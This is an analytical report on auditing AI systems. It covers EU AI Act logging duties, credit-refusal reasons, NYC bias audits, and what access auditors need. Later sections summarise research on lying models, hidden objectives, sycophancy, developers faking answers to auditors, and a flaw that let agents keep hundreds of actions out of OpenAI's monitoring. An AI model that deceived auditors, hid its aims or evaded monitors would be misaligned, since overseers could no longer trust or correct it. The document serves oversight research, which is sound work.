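None of these duties applies yet. Articles 12 and 19 were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, giving the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, and it entered into force three days later, six days before the first deadline (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The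 new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Article 26 is in the same section of the Act as Article 19 and was postponed with it. If a client asks in October 2026 whether its recruitment system complies with Article 12, the checker should answer that the duty does not yet apply, because reporting that the system complies would suggest that somebody had tested the logs.

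### What the Act leaves unspecified

Article 12 states the log's purposes but specifies its fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For these systems, VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) lists the minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A checker can confirm that each item is present. But the minimum does not include input that produced no match, so an auditor could not use it to measure how often the system failed to recognise someone in the database.

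For other high-risk systems, the Act does not specify how precise the times must be or which entries need a common identifier. The retention rule also depends on who controls a log. If an outside provider hosts the model and the deployer runs the payment software, the provider may hold the messages and the deployer may hold the approvals, with neither required to hold both. A contract should specify who keeps each log and how the other party can request it.

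The requirement to keep logs for an "appropriate" period is also hard to check. A firm that deletes all its logs after six months meets the minimum, but may still have kept them too briefly if the harm its system can do usually takes a year to come to light. The draft European logging standard, *prEN 18229-1* from CEN (the European Committee for Standardization), partly addresses this. If an identified hazard could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

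That draft works together with an international one, ISO/IEC 24970. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the Act. In June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, about six months before the first duties apply. That is a tight schedule for providers that want to rely on it, because following a European standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the EU's Official Journal cites the standard.

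CEN's draft of the international standard, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, groups the events that trigger logging under ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. These events include software errors, user requests and their outcomes, suspected attacks, and signs that the model's behaviour has drifted. According to VDE's summary, the required log contents mainly cover errors, with their code, severity, retries and fallback. VDE also lists times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers, and notes that the draft imposes no fixed format. An unapproved payment can go through without any software error, so a firm could follow the draft and still lack the link from approval to payment that R3 requires.

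According to the draft's introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running". This is true of unforeseen incidents, but it is a poor reason to leave out a field that a known duty requires, because the author of a requirement can work out in advance which fields the duty requires.

CEN's European draft also defines traceability more narrowly than many auditors would like. The logs have to support a sufficient account of how the system functioned for an authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A credit model could meet both conditions even if the lender sent applicants the wrong reasons for refusal. The draft's definition of an event is useful, though, because it includes an expected change that does not occur. A provider could therefore log "no approval received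 by 11:00" as an event, and an auditor would not have to guess what a missing entry means.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a consumer's application to give the reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation requires a statement of reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal reasons. Telling the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

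The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) quotes this wording and attributes it to the statute and the regulation, but it comes from the official commentary on Regulation B.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation B, applied this to AI in its Circular 2023-03 of September 2023. It stated that lenders using complex models could not simply pick reasons from the regulation's sample form unless those were the actual reasons. Guda and colleagues report that the CFPB withdrew the circular, along with other guidance, as of 12 May 2025, but that the 2026 amendments to Regulation B left section 1002.9(b)(2) unchanged. The lender's duty therefore remains, and a checker should cite the regulation for it.

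An ordinary event log cannot show that a lender met this duty. Suppose the log of a refusal contains the application, the score of 78, the pass mark of 100 and the notice, which gives "existing debts" as the principal reason. The notice is accurate if the model took off most points for debts, but wrong if it took off most points for a short credit history. The log would be the same in either case, so it fails the sufficiency test.

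The missing information is how much each factor contributed to the score. With a points-based scorecard, the lender can read this directly. The commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
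|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Existing debts | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Payment record | 26 | 21 | None |
| **Total** | **78** | **105** | |

The principal reasons are existing debts and length of credit history. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average of all applicants, which can rank the factors differently, so the requirement should name the method. It should also make the lender keep the scorecard version and the comparison averages, because next year's averages will differ.

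A neural network has no such column of points, but lenders can estimate each factor's contribution with methods such as SHAP, which averages the factor's effect over many combinations of the others, or LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one decision. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) reviews evidence against relying on either method without checks. Researchers have built biased models for which SHAP produces harmless-looking explanations, and LIME can explain the same decision differently on different runs. At a minimum, a checker needs the preserved model and permission to rerun it with changed inputs. If the notice gives existing debts as a reason, but cutting them to almost nothing barely changes the score, the notice is probably wrong.

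This duty requires more than the office assistant's rules did, because it concerns how the model reached a result. The explanation has to connect the facts about one applicant to that applicant's score accurately enough to identify the main factors, but it does not have to give a full account of the model's internals.

Compliance is harder to check when several AI agents share the decision. Guda and colleagues describe a system they deployed to verify customers' identities for a consumer credit product, which automated about four in five cases. One agent fetched documents, another drew conclusions from them and a third combined the results, so the team had to record the messages between agents to see what each had contributed. No agent framework they used produced a record that could support a refusal notice without extra software. Internal audit also found that nobody could match the tool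 logs to their cases, and that an outdated policy in the document store had led the system to ask customers for unnecessary checks.

These are the practitioners' own observations from one deployment, though both faults are plausible. A case number on every entry would fix the first fault, and recording the policy version would expose the second. Neither change would show how much weight a language model gave to a document. The lender can avoid that problem by using the agents only to collect and check facts, and leaving the decision to a scorecard.

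US bank supervisors have not filled the gap. According to Guda and colleagues, three federal agencies revised their guidance on managing model risk in April 2026, and the revised guidance expressly excludes generative and agentic AI.

### A fraud model that could not account for its refusals

Pathak describes an audit that depended on the same question. An unnamed financial firm used a neural network to screen 50,000 transactions a day for fraud. The network was 98.46% accurate, and the firm's monitoring showed nothing wrong. Auditors then asked why the model had refused one particular transaction. The firm had SHAP and LIME, but by Pathak's account it could not produce an explanation that met the required standard.

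Pathak's remedy is a weekly "Explainability Debt Score", the share of sampled decisions whose explanation quality falls below 0.75. Staff sample 500 decisions, and each explanation gets a quality rating from 0 to 1. Half of the rating depends on how much of the prediction the top eight factors account for, 30% on whether SHAP and LIME rank the factors alike, and 20% on whether similar decisions get similar explanations from week to week. The score rose from 0.11 at launch to 0.23 on the day of the audit, a year later.

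Several of the figures do not fit together.

- Pathak says that the score breached its limit in week 52. The limit was 0.25, and the score was 0.23.
- Transactions above $10,000 supposedly accounted for 0.18 of the 0.23, although they made up 12% of the volume. Even if every one of them had lacked a good explanation, they could have added at most 0.12. The weekly sample did include extra large transactions, but at the failure rate of 0.62 that Pathak gives for them, the extra ones alone would have added about 0.25, more than the whole score.
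- The paper claims that a trend of 0.008 a week predicted the breach six months ahead. The score was 0.17 in week 26, so at that rate it would have passed 0.25 in week 36 and reached about 0.38 by week 52.

The paper's legal framing is also doubtful. Pathak dates enforcement of the AI Act's transparency requirements in Article 13 to 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it along with Article 12. Pathak also claims that Article 13 makes firms explain individual decisions on demand, though elsewhere describes it more accurately as requiring enough transparency for deployers to interpret the output. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 13 may not cover this model. The 0.75 threshold came from the firm's own consultations. Verma and colleagues note that the Act prescribes no techniques for achieving explainability in an audit,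 so it could not have supplied a threshold.

The anecdote is still a fair warning against using accuracy figures to judge a single decision, and the score can't be used that way either. Two methods can repeatedly agree on the wrong factor, and good explanations of the other 77% don't help a customer whose own refusal lacks an accurate reason. The score could be useful as an internal alarm. But if a duty applies to single decisions, the firm should produce and store the reasons when it makes each decision, while it still has the exact model and inputs.

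### Selection rates under New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion in New York City. An employer may use this software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

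For a tool that selects or rejects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group and compares it with the highest:

selection rate = people selected ÷ people assessed

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

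Suppose a tool selects 120 of 400 men (30%) and 44 of 200 women (22%). The impact ratio for women is 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73, which is below a common benchmark of 0.8, the "four-fifths rule" in the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection.

With so few people selected, some of the gap could be chance. If the applicants are treated as a sample of all those the tool might assess, an approximate 95% interval for the true ratio is:

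0.73 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/44 − 1/200 + 1/120 − 1/400)) = 0.54 to 0.99

The true ratio could therefore be well below 0.8 or close to 1, and this record is too small to show which. At the same selection rates, the whole interval would fall below 0.8 only with about 12 times as many applicants (some 4,800 men and 2,400 women), which a small employer may never have.

This uncertainty matters if the duty concerns whether the tool tends to select women at less than four-fifths of the rate for men, which can't be determined from these data. It doesn't affect a duty that concerns only the ratio among these 600 people, which is known to be 0.73. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply. Although the law is about a rate, the duty it creates is about the employer's process, so a compliance check needs the date of the audit, evidence of the auditor's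 independence, and the published summary, among a few other things.

The auditor needs only a few fields to calculate the ratio:

- a code for each applicant, so that nobody counts twice
- the applicant's sex and race or ethnicity
- the outcome or score
- the date of the assessment
- the tool and its version

None of these is internal to the model, although an auditor who wanted to know why the ratio was low might well ask how the tool ranks applicants. An auditor without the employer's data would have to estimate the rates by testing the tool, and the results would depend on what access the auditor had.

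The sensitive field is also the one most likely to be blank, because applicants can decline to state their sex or race. Suppose 30 more people applied without stating their sex, and the tool selected 10 of them. If those 10 were women and the other 20 were men, the ratio would be (54/210) ÷ (120/420) = 0.90. If the 10 were men and the 20 were women, it would be (44/220) ÷ (130/410) = 0.63. Although fewer than 5% of the applicants are missing a field, the record is no longer enough to determine whether the ratio among these applicants was below 0.8. The city's rules leave such applicants out of the calculation but require the audit to report their number, which at least lets a reader work out the range.

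### The "Inspector" and the facts it never receives

Checks like these take staff time, and a system that changes every week needs them often. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for making some kinds of system comply with the EU AI Act. They argue that only software can keep up, and propose a pair of programs. The "Inspector" uses information about an AI system to determine whether it complies. If it does not, the "Mechanic" tries to repair it, for example by correcting a dataset or retraining a model, and the Inspector checks again. The paper is a blueprint with a proposed benchmark and has no results from a working Inspector.

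Marino and Lane set three demands on what the Inspector receives.

| Demand | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | It covers every aspect of the system that could affect compliance | Data practices, human oversight, accuracy, intended use, whether the system is open source |
| Concurrent | It describes the system's current state | Today's logs, anomalies and attacks |
| Attestable | Somebody can verify information from untrusted sources | The origin of training data bought from another company |

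The first demand is the most important, because an omission can let a violation pass the check. Marino and Lane call this a "false positive", since they use "positive" to mean "compliant", but "false pass" is less confusing. They consider it the more serious error, because the Mechanic then repairs nothing and the violation continues.

Marino and Lane's Inspector could still avoid a false pass from an omission by passing a payment only on positive evidence of approval, like a gate that blocks by default. But it can only find compliance or non-compliance, so without that evidence it would have to report a violation that may not have happened. It needs to be able to return the third verdict, undecidable, and name the missing fact.

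Requiring positive evidence does not help when the omitted fact is the one that triggers the duty. If the firm starts using its office assistant to rank job applicants, but the Inspector's input still describes the assistant as an email and payment tool, the Inspector will not apply any high-risk duties. Its pass will be false even if there is good evidence for every condition it tests. The check should establish the system's actual use from a source other than the registration form, such as the list of databases the system reads or a yearly interview with the department that uses it.

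The demand for current information is reasonable for logs and attacks, where Marino and Lane say information can be out of date within a fraction of a second. It is excessive for many process duties, since a quality manual does not change from hour to hour. Setting a separate deadline for each condition would take less work. The third demand raises the problem of proving that submitted information is true, which Marino and Lane acknowledge is still open where the checker cannot see the data itself.

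They also require a finding of non-compliance to identify the provision and the part of the system at fault, because an overall score would not show the Mechanic where to start. This requirement is sensible for human staff too, and it makes the Inspector's mistakes easier to find.

### Legal terms that a program cannot settle

Even an Inspector with every fact about a system would have trouble applying some of the Act's wording. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. According to Guda and colleagues, oversight must increase with the system's autonomy, and overseers must be able to stop the system. Parts of this are easy to test, but others require a judgement that can't be read from a log.

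| Legal term | What a program can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Logs kept for "at least six months" | The age of the entries | Nothing further |
| A retention period "appropriate" to the system's purpose | The period set | Whether harm would come to light within it |
| Effective human oversight | Whether a named overseer exists, whether the stop command works in a trial, how many cases each overseer handles | Whether the overseer understands the cases and would step in |
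| Training data reasonably free from errors | The error rate in a sample | How many errors are acceptable for this use |

Suppose one employee reviews 400 of a system's decisions in an eight-hour day. A program can calculate that this leaves 72 seconds for each, and it can confirm that the stop button works. It cannot determine whether 72 seconds is enough, since that depends on what the employee has to read and how much harm a wrong decision would do. If a regulator or a firm set a minimum of, say, two minutes, the program could check whether reviews met it. But an employee could pass that check by leaving each case open for two minutes without reading it.

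This is the same problem as replacing "contains personal data" with "carries the personal-data tag" in R1. Numerical limits help find the worst cases quickly, and 400 reviews a day per person should probably trigger an alarm. But a person still has to judge whether the oversight is appropriate, as with any subjective condition, and the record of that judgement should include the workload they assumed. If the workload later doubles, the program can't decide whether the oversight is still appropriate, but it can report that the assumption no longer holds and that a new judgement is needed.

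## When an outside auditor needs access to the model itself

An outside auditor can check R3 from the payment and approval records alone, without access to the model. Other claims are about the model itself, for example that it would treat two groups of job applicants alike, that it cannot help someone build a weapon, or that it has no aim hidden from its developer. A log of past runs covers only people who have already applied, and it may contain nothing relevant to weapons or hidden aims, so the auditor has to test the model or look inside it. A firm that rents its model can usually offer only testing, because deeper access requires the provider's agreement.

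### The dispute over black-box access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, 2024) argues that an auditor needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. Seeing the training data, the training procedure, or the model's architecture without its weights can reveal bad practice. In the paper's example, Facebook's news feed around 2017 gave emotional reactions five times as much weight as likes, which an early look at the training objective might have caught. But the same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so only the finished model provides direct evidence about the system people use. Queries also expose few trade secrets, and an auditor can reuse one test on many models.

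Casper and colleagues argue that being able to query a model is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only send queries can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and cannot tell whether the model refused a harmful request or a separate filter caught it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can compute how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures directly. If the auditor can also retrain the model on a few examples, they can find out whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it.

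Their example of what access to internals adds is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. If an auditor worries that a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics, testing can only collect examples in which it did not. The auditor would have stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal values whether the user was conservative or liberal, because the model would then have no information about the user's politics to act on.

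These positions conflict less than they seem to. Cen and Alur acknowledge that black-box access is not enough for every purpose, since it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or working practices. They would start with queries and add access when a particular test requires it, whereas Casper and colleagues would start with the most thorough audit and manage the security risks. They do disagree on one fact. Cen and Alur write that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but Casper and colleagues rightly point out that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.

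Both papers rely mainly on argument and other people's experiments. Later researchers broke the question into parts and began to measure them. Charnock and colleagues, who treat time separately, note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That leaves little time to design a new test or repeat one that gave a surprising result. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, compared the value of access with that of more queries and computing power.

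### Measuring what access is worth

Their method has seven steps.

1. Choose the property to audit, such as the gap between a model's predictions for two groups.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error in the auditor's estimate of that gap.
3. Design a probe, a small neural network that stands in for the auditor. It takes in what the auditor can obtain from the audited model and gives an answer. It learns from examples whose true answers are known.
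4. List the auditor's resources and choose several levels of each.
5. Train and test a probe at every combination of levels.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score for each combination.
7. Connect the combinations that have equal scores, like contour lines on a map.

The contour lines show when one resource can replace another. For example, if 50 queries plus some internal values scored as well as 500 queries alone, an auditor could accept either. If extra queries never improved the score, they could not replace the internal values.

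Goyal and colleagues varied access to the model, the number of queries, and the size of the probe, which represents computing power. Access starts with the model's output, then adds the numerical scores behind it, and then the hidden layers, beginning with the one nearest the output. Hidden layers are the stages of computation between input and output.

| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
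|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer return the model's answer to this input, or to another one? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
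| Probe size (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness gaps.** The gap is the difference between the two groups' average predictions, so selection rates of 30% and 22% give a gap of 0.08. The impact ratio under Local Law 144 instead divides one rate by the other. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them. An auditor negotiating access for a bias audit should therefore ask for more queries before asking for hidden layers.

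**Substituted answers.** The simulated developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's result for a different input, one for which the model makes the opposite prediction with similar confidence. The probe's score is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

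With predictions alone, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters the probe had. A bare "yes" or "no" looks the same whichever input produced it. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the layer nearest the input keeps information about the query that later layers lose. With all of these combined, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, and using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

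The result undermines the guarantee that Cen and Alur claimed for black-box audits, but it does not show that substitution is undetectable from outputs. The probe was applied to one answer at a time, from a model it had not been exposed to before. An auditor who sent many related queries to the same model might notice inconsistencies among the answers, but the experiment did not test this.

The transcripts for the lying test came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In the main test, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

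| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, a probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it had all 3,000 transcripts. Results differed widely between models. Using only the text of the reply, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, deeper layers also kept improving the score, and more transcripts could make up for having no hidden layer. A rule that every auditor should get exactly one hidden layer would suit some models and not others.

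### Lies the detector had not seen

Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on three other kinds of lie. In one, the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicts its established description of itself.

With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. On lies where the model changed its choice of answer, the probes did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. For these lies, the score was highest when the probe used only word probabilities, and it fell slightly as hidden layers were added. Using more transcripts also lowered the average score on the new kinds of lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 at each hidden layer.

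The drop probably occurred because the probes learned to detect something other than lying. The probes were not given the instruction to deceive, but the model was, and its hidden layers may carry traces of that instruction. A probe can score well by detecting those traces. On Llama, the drop was smallest for lies about self-description, which fits this explanation because the model may have been instructed to lie there too.

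An auditor should be cautious with all these numbers. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs each, trained on invented data. The lie test used real language models but only benchmark transcripts, and not every model had data for every kind of lie. The scores are lower bounds on what each set of resources allows, because a better method than these probes might achieve more. But the contour maps may overstate what an auditor could achieve with these probes, because they show the best of 64 runs as judged on the test data.

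The experiments also leave out much of what Casper and colleagues asked for. Goyal and colleagues tested reading the model's hidden layers, but not retraining it, using its gradients to search for failures, or examining its training data. The small gains from deeper layers therefore do not show that full access is of little use.

### Evidence that something is absent

The hardest claims to audit are claims that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of testing can establish them. Testing can show that a model has an ability, or bound its bias on specified inputs. But a model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same results as a model that never had one. Test results therefore fail the sufficiency test for these claims, because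 the two models require different verdicts.

For a model that hides perfectly, the argument is correct. For any other model, testing provides some evidence, and the amount depends on how likely the test is to reveal the objective. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden objective. If the test would reveal one with probability d, and never raises a false alarm, the chance after a clean result is:

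0.1 × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × d)

| Chance that the test reveals a hidden objective, d | Chance of one after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The word "cannot" in the title is therefore too strong unless d is zero. The main obstacle is that nobody knows d. Researchers can plant objectives in models and count how many an auditor finds, but an objective that arose by accident in training might be harder to find than a planted one.

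Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons", the developer would supply a probe that detects from internal values when a request falls under the claim, an experiment showing which components the refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce all three on protected hardware that keeps the weights sealed, and publish the result either way. They report that similar probes for deception have reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in realistic scenarios, and they set 0.95 as the minimum.

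A minimum of this kind may give false reassurance, as the transfer results show. The probes that Goyal and colleagues trained would have passed it easily on familiar lies (0.99) but failed badly on unfamiliar ones (0.67). Seth and Sankarapu want the verifier, not the developer, to control the held-out test scenarios. This helps only if those scenarios differ in kind from the examples the probe learned from, and no verifier can include a kind of deception that nobody has thought of. So evidence from internals has the same weakness as evidence from tests, though it may still give a higher d.

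There is some evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors. In an auditing game that both papers cite, auditors with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to an API (a remote interface for sending queries) did not. Because the successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, the game does not show how much access to the weights helped. It also does not show whether auditors could prove that a model has no hidden objective.

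Seth and Sankarapu concede that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap by itself, and that standardised internal evidence could create the same false confidence in a more technical form, so they want a voluntary pilot rather than a legal mandate. They consider the simpler methods feasible today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but call the full set "aspirational" for models above about 400 billion.

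Their claim about what governance "demands" has weaker support. It rests on an inventory of 21 laws, guidelines and company policies, which they graded themselves on whether independent verifiers have the access each one presumes. They checked four of the 21 against the primary text and used secondary sources for the rest. Some grades also depend on how they interpret a law. They describe California's SB 53 as requiring developers to publish a report on how they assess catastrophic risk and to report critical incidents within 15 days. They infer from this that developers must be able to show that hidden objectives are absent, which is much harder than describing a risk assessment, and they give the law their worst grade on that basis.

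Both authors work at Lexsi Labs and had already argued for interpretability as a governance tool in *Interpretability as Alignment*. Any company that sells interpretability tools would gain from their recommendation, so a policymaker who plans to rely on the grades should find out whether Lexsi Labs sells such tools and have someone else repeat the grading.

### Which claims need which access

The table lists the least access that could support each kind of claim. The entries on fairness, substituted answers and lies follow from the experiments, and the others follow from the arguments above.

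| Claim | Least access that can support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system followed a rule about its actions, such as R3 | Deployment records; no access to the model | The records must be complete |
| The model's average outputs for two groups differ by at most a stated amount | Black-box, with enough queries | Holds only for inputs like those tested |
| The model can do a certain thing | Black-box | One repeatable demonstration is enough, but a failure to produce one proves little |
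| The developer returned the model's real answers | Raw scores and hidden layers, if the auditor judges answers singly | Detection is far from reliable, and a developer might fake the internals too |
| The model cannot do a certain dangerous thing | Black-box access to a version that does not refuse, plus the ability to retrain it | A more skilled tester might still succeed |
| A given reply is a lie of a known kind | Reply text for some models; one hidden layer for more reliable detection | Fails on unfamiliar kinds of lie |
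| Training did not reward a certain behaviour | Training data, reward records and source code | The developer may select what the auditor sees |
| The developer follows its own safety policy | Internal documents, decision records and staff interviews | Staff may not speak freely |
| The model has no hidden objective | None is known to be enough; full access to weights and training data gives the best chance of finding one | Nobody knows how often a search would miss |

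Auditors sometimes need evidence that more access to the model would not provide. Even with full access to the weights, they could not tell whether managers ignored a warning, just as they could not measure a fairness gap by interviewing every manager.

### Levels of access and levels of assurance

An auditor and a developer have to agree on access that meets these needs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access to make such agreements easier.

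| Level | Model access | Information about the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A major jump, or a release decision that depends on the result |

These levels are convenient for a contract, but they tie information to model access. An auditor checking whether a developer followed its safety policy needs comprehensive information but may not need access to hidden layers, and so would do better to ask for each item separately.

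*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence their conclusions justify rather than by the access the auditor has. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, the auditor relies less on the company and examines the whole organisation. At AAL-4, the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

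They want auditors to receive information in proportion to the scope of the audit, including model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. They also want auditors to choose their own criteria, and conclusions to lapse once their assumptions no longer hold. These proposals seem sound, though they come partly from auditors themselves, among them staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, three of the organisations that OpenAI later engaged.

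### OpenAI's four agreements

Outside evaluators previously had less access. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API that gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version and the unedited chain of thought. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI to examine how it monitors its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. An auditor with only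 API access would have had little chance of finding this weakness, because it was in OpenAI's internal monitoring, not in the model. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

In September, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The newsletter thezvi has the most detailed account of the terms, quoting OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

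| Assessor | Subject | What it may see | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and saved training versions, relevant training data, evaluation results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Six people for four months; two public reports |
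| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Saved versions, samples of the model's work in training and testing, and monitoring records, all from that run | METR sets its own priorities within the run; the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, behaviour data, documents supporting OpenAI's safety case | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models; a follow-up of about eight weeks intended for early 2027 |
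| Goodfire | Training runs, examined with interpretability tools | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than to an audit, since its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. METR's work is closer to an audit, but OpenAI acknowledges that it is narrower than METR proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is a central task for an embedded evaluator.

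Apollo Research's assignment is the best designed, because it replaces one unprovable claim with four narrower ones.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers | The training data and the rewards |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The tests, and evidence that they catch planted cases |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Complete records of internal use |
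| The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable | Trials with models known to be subverting |

The claim about internal use is the most vulnerable to selection bias. If Apollo Research receives only the behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged, it can find attempts the monitors caught but not those they missed. METR and Redwood had the same problem at first with the Hugging Face transcripts. To support the claim, Apollo Research would need to draw its own sample from all internal use, flagged or not.

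### How far this falls short of employee-level access

An ordinary OpenAI researcher can ask a colleague what went wrong with a training run and read old discussions about it on Slack. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, says in a Boise State Public Radio report that none of the four assessors has access to Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may speak to. The assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

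These limits matter most for claims about the company. An engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning is unlikely to be on a list the company draws up, and may not want the company to know they talked to an assessor. The approved list matters less when an assessor wants to know how a monitoring program works, because almost any engineer on the project could explain it.

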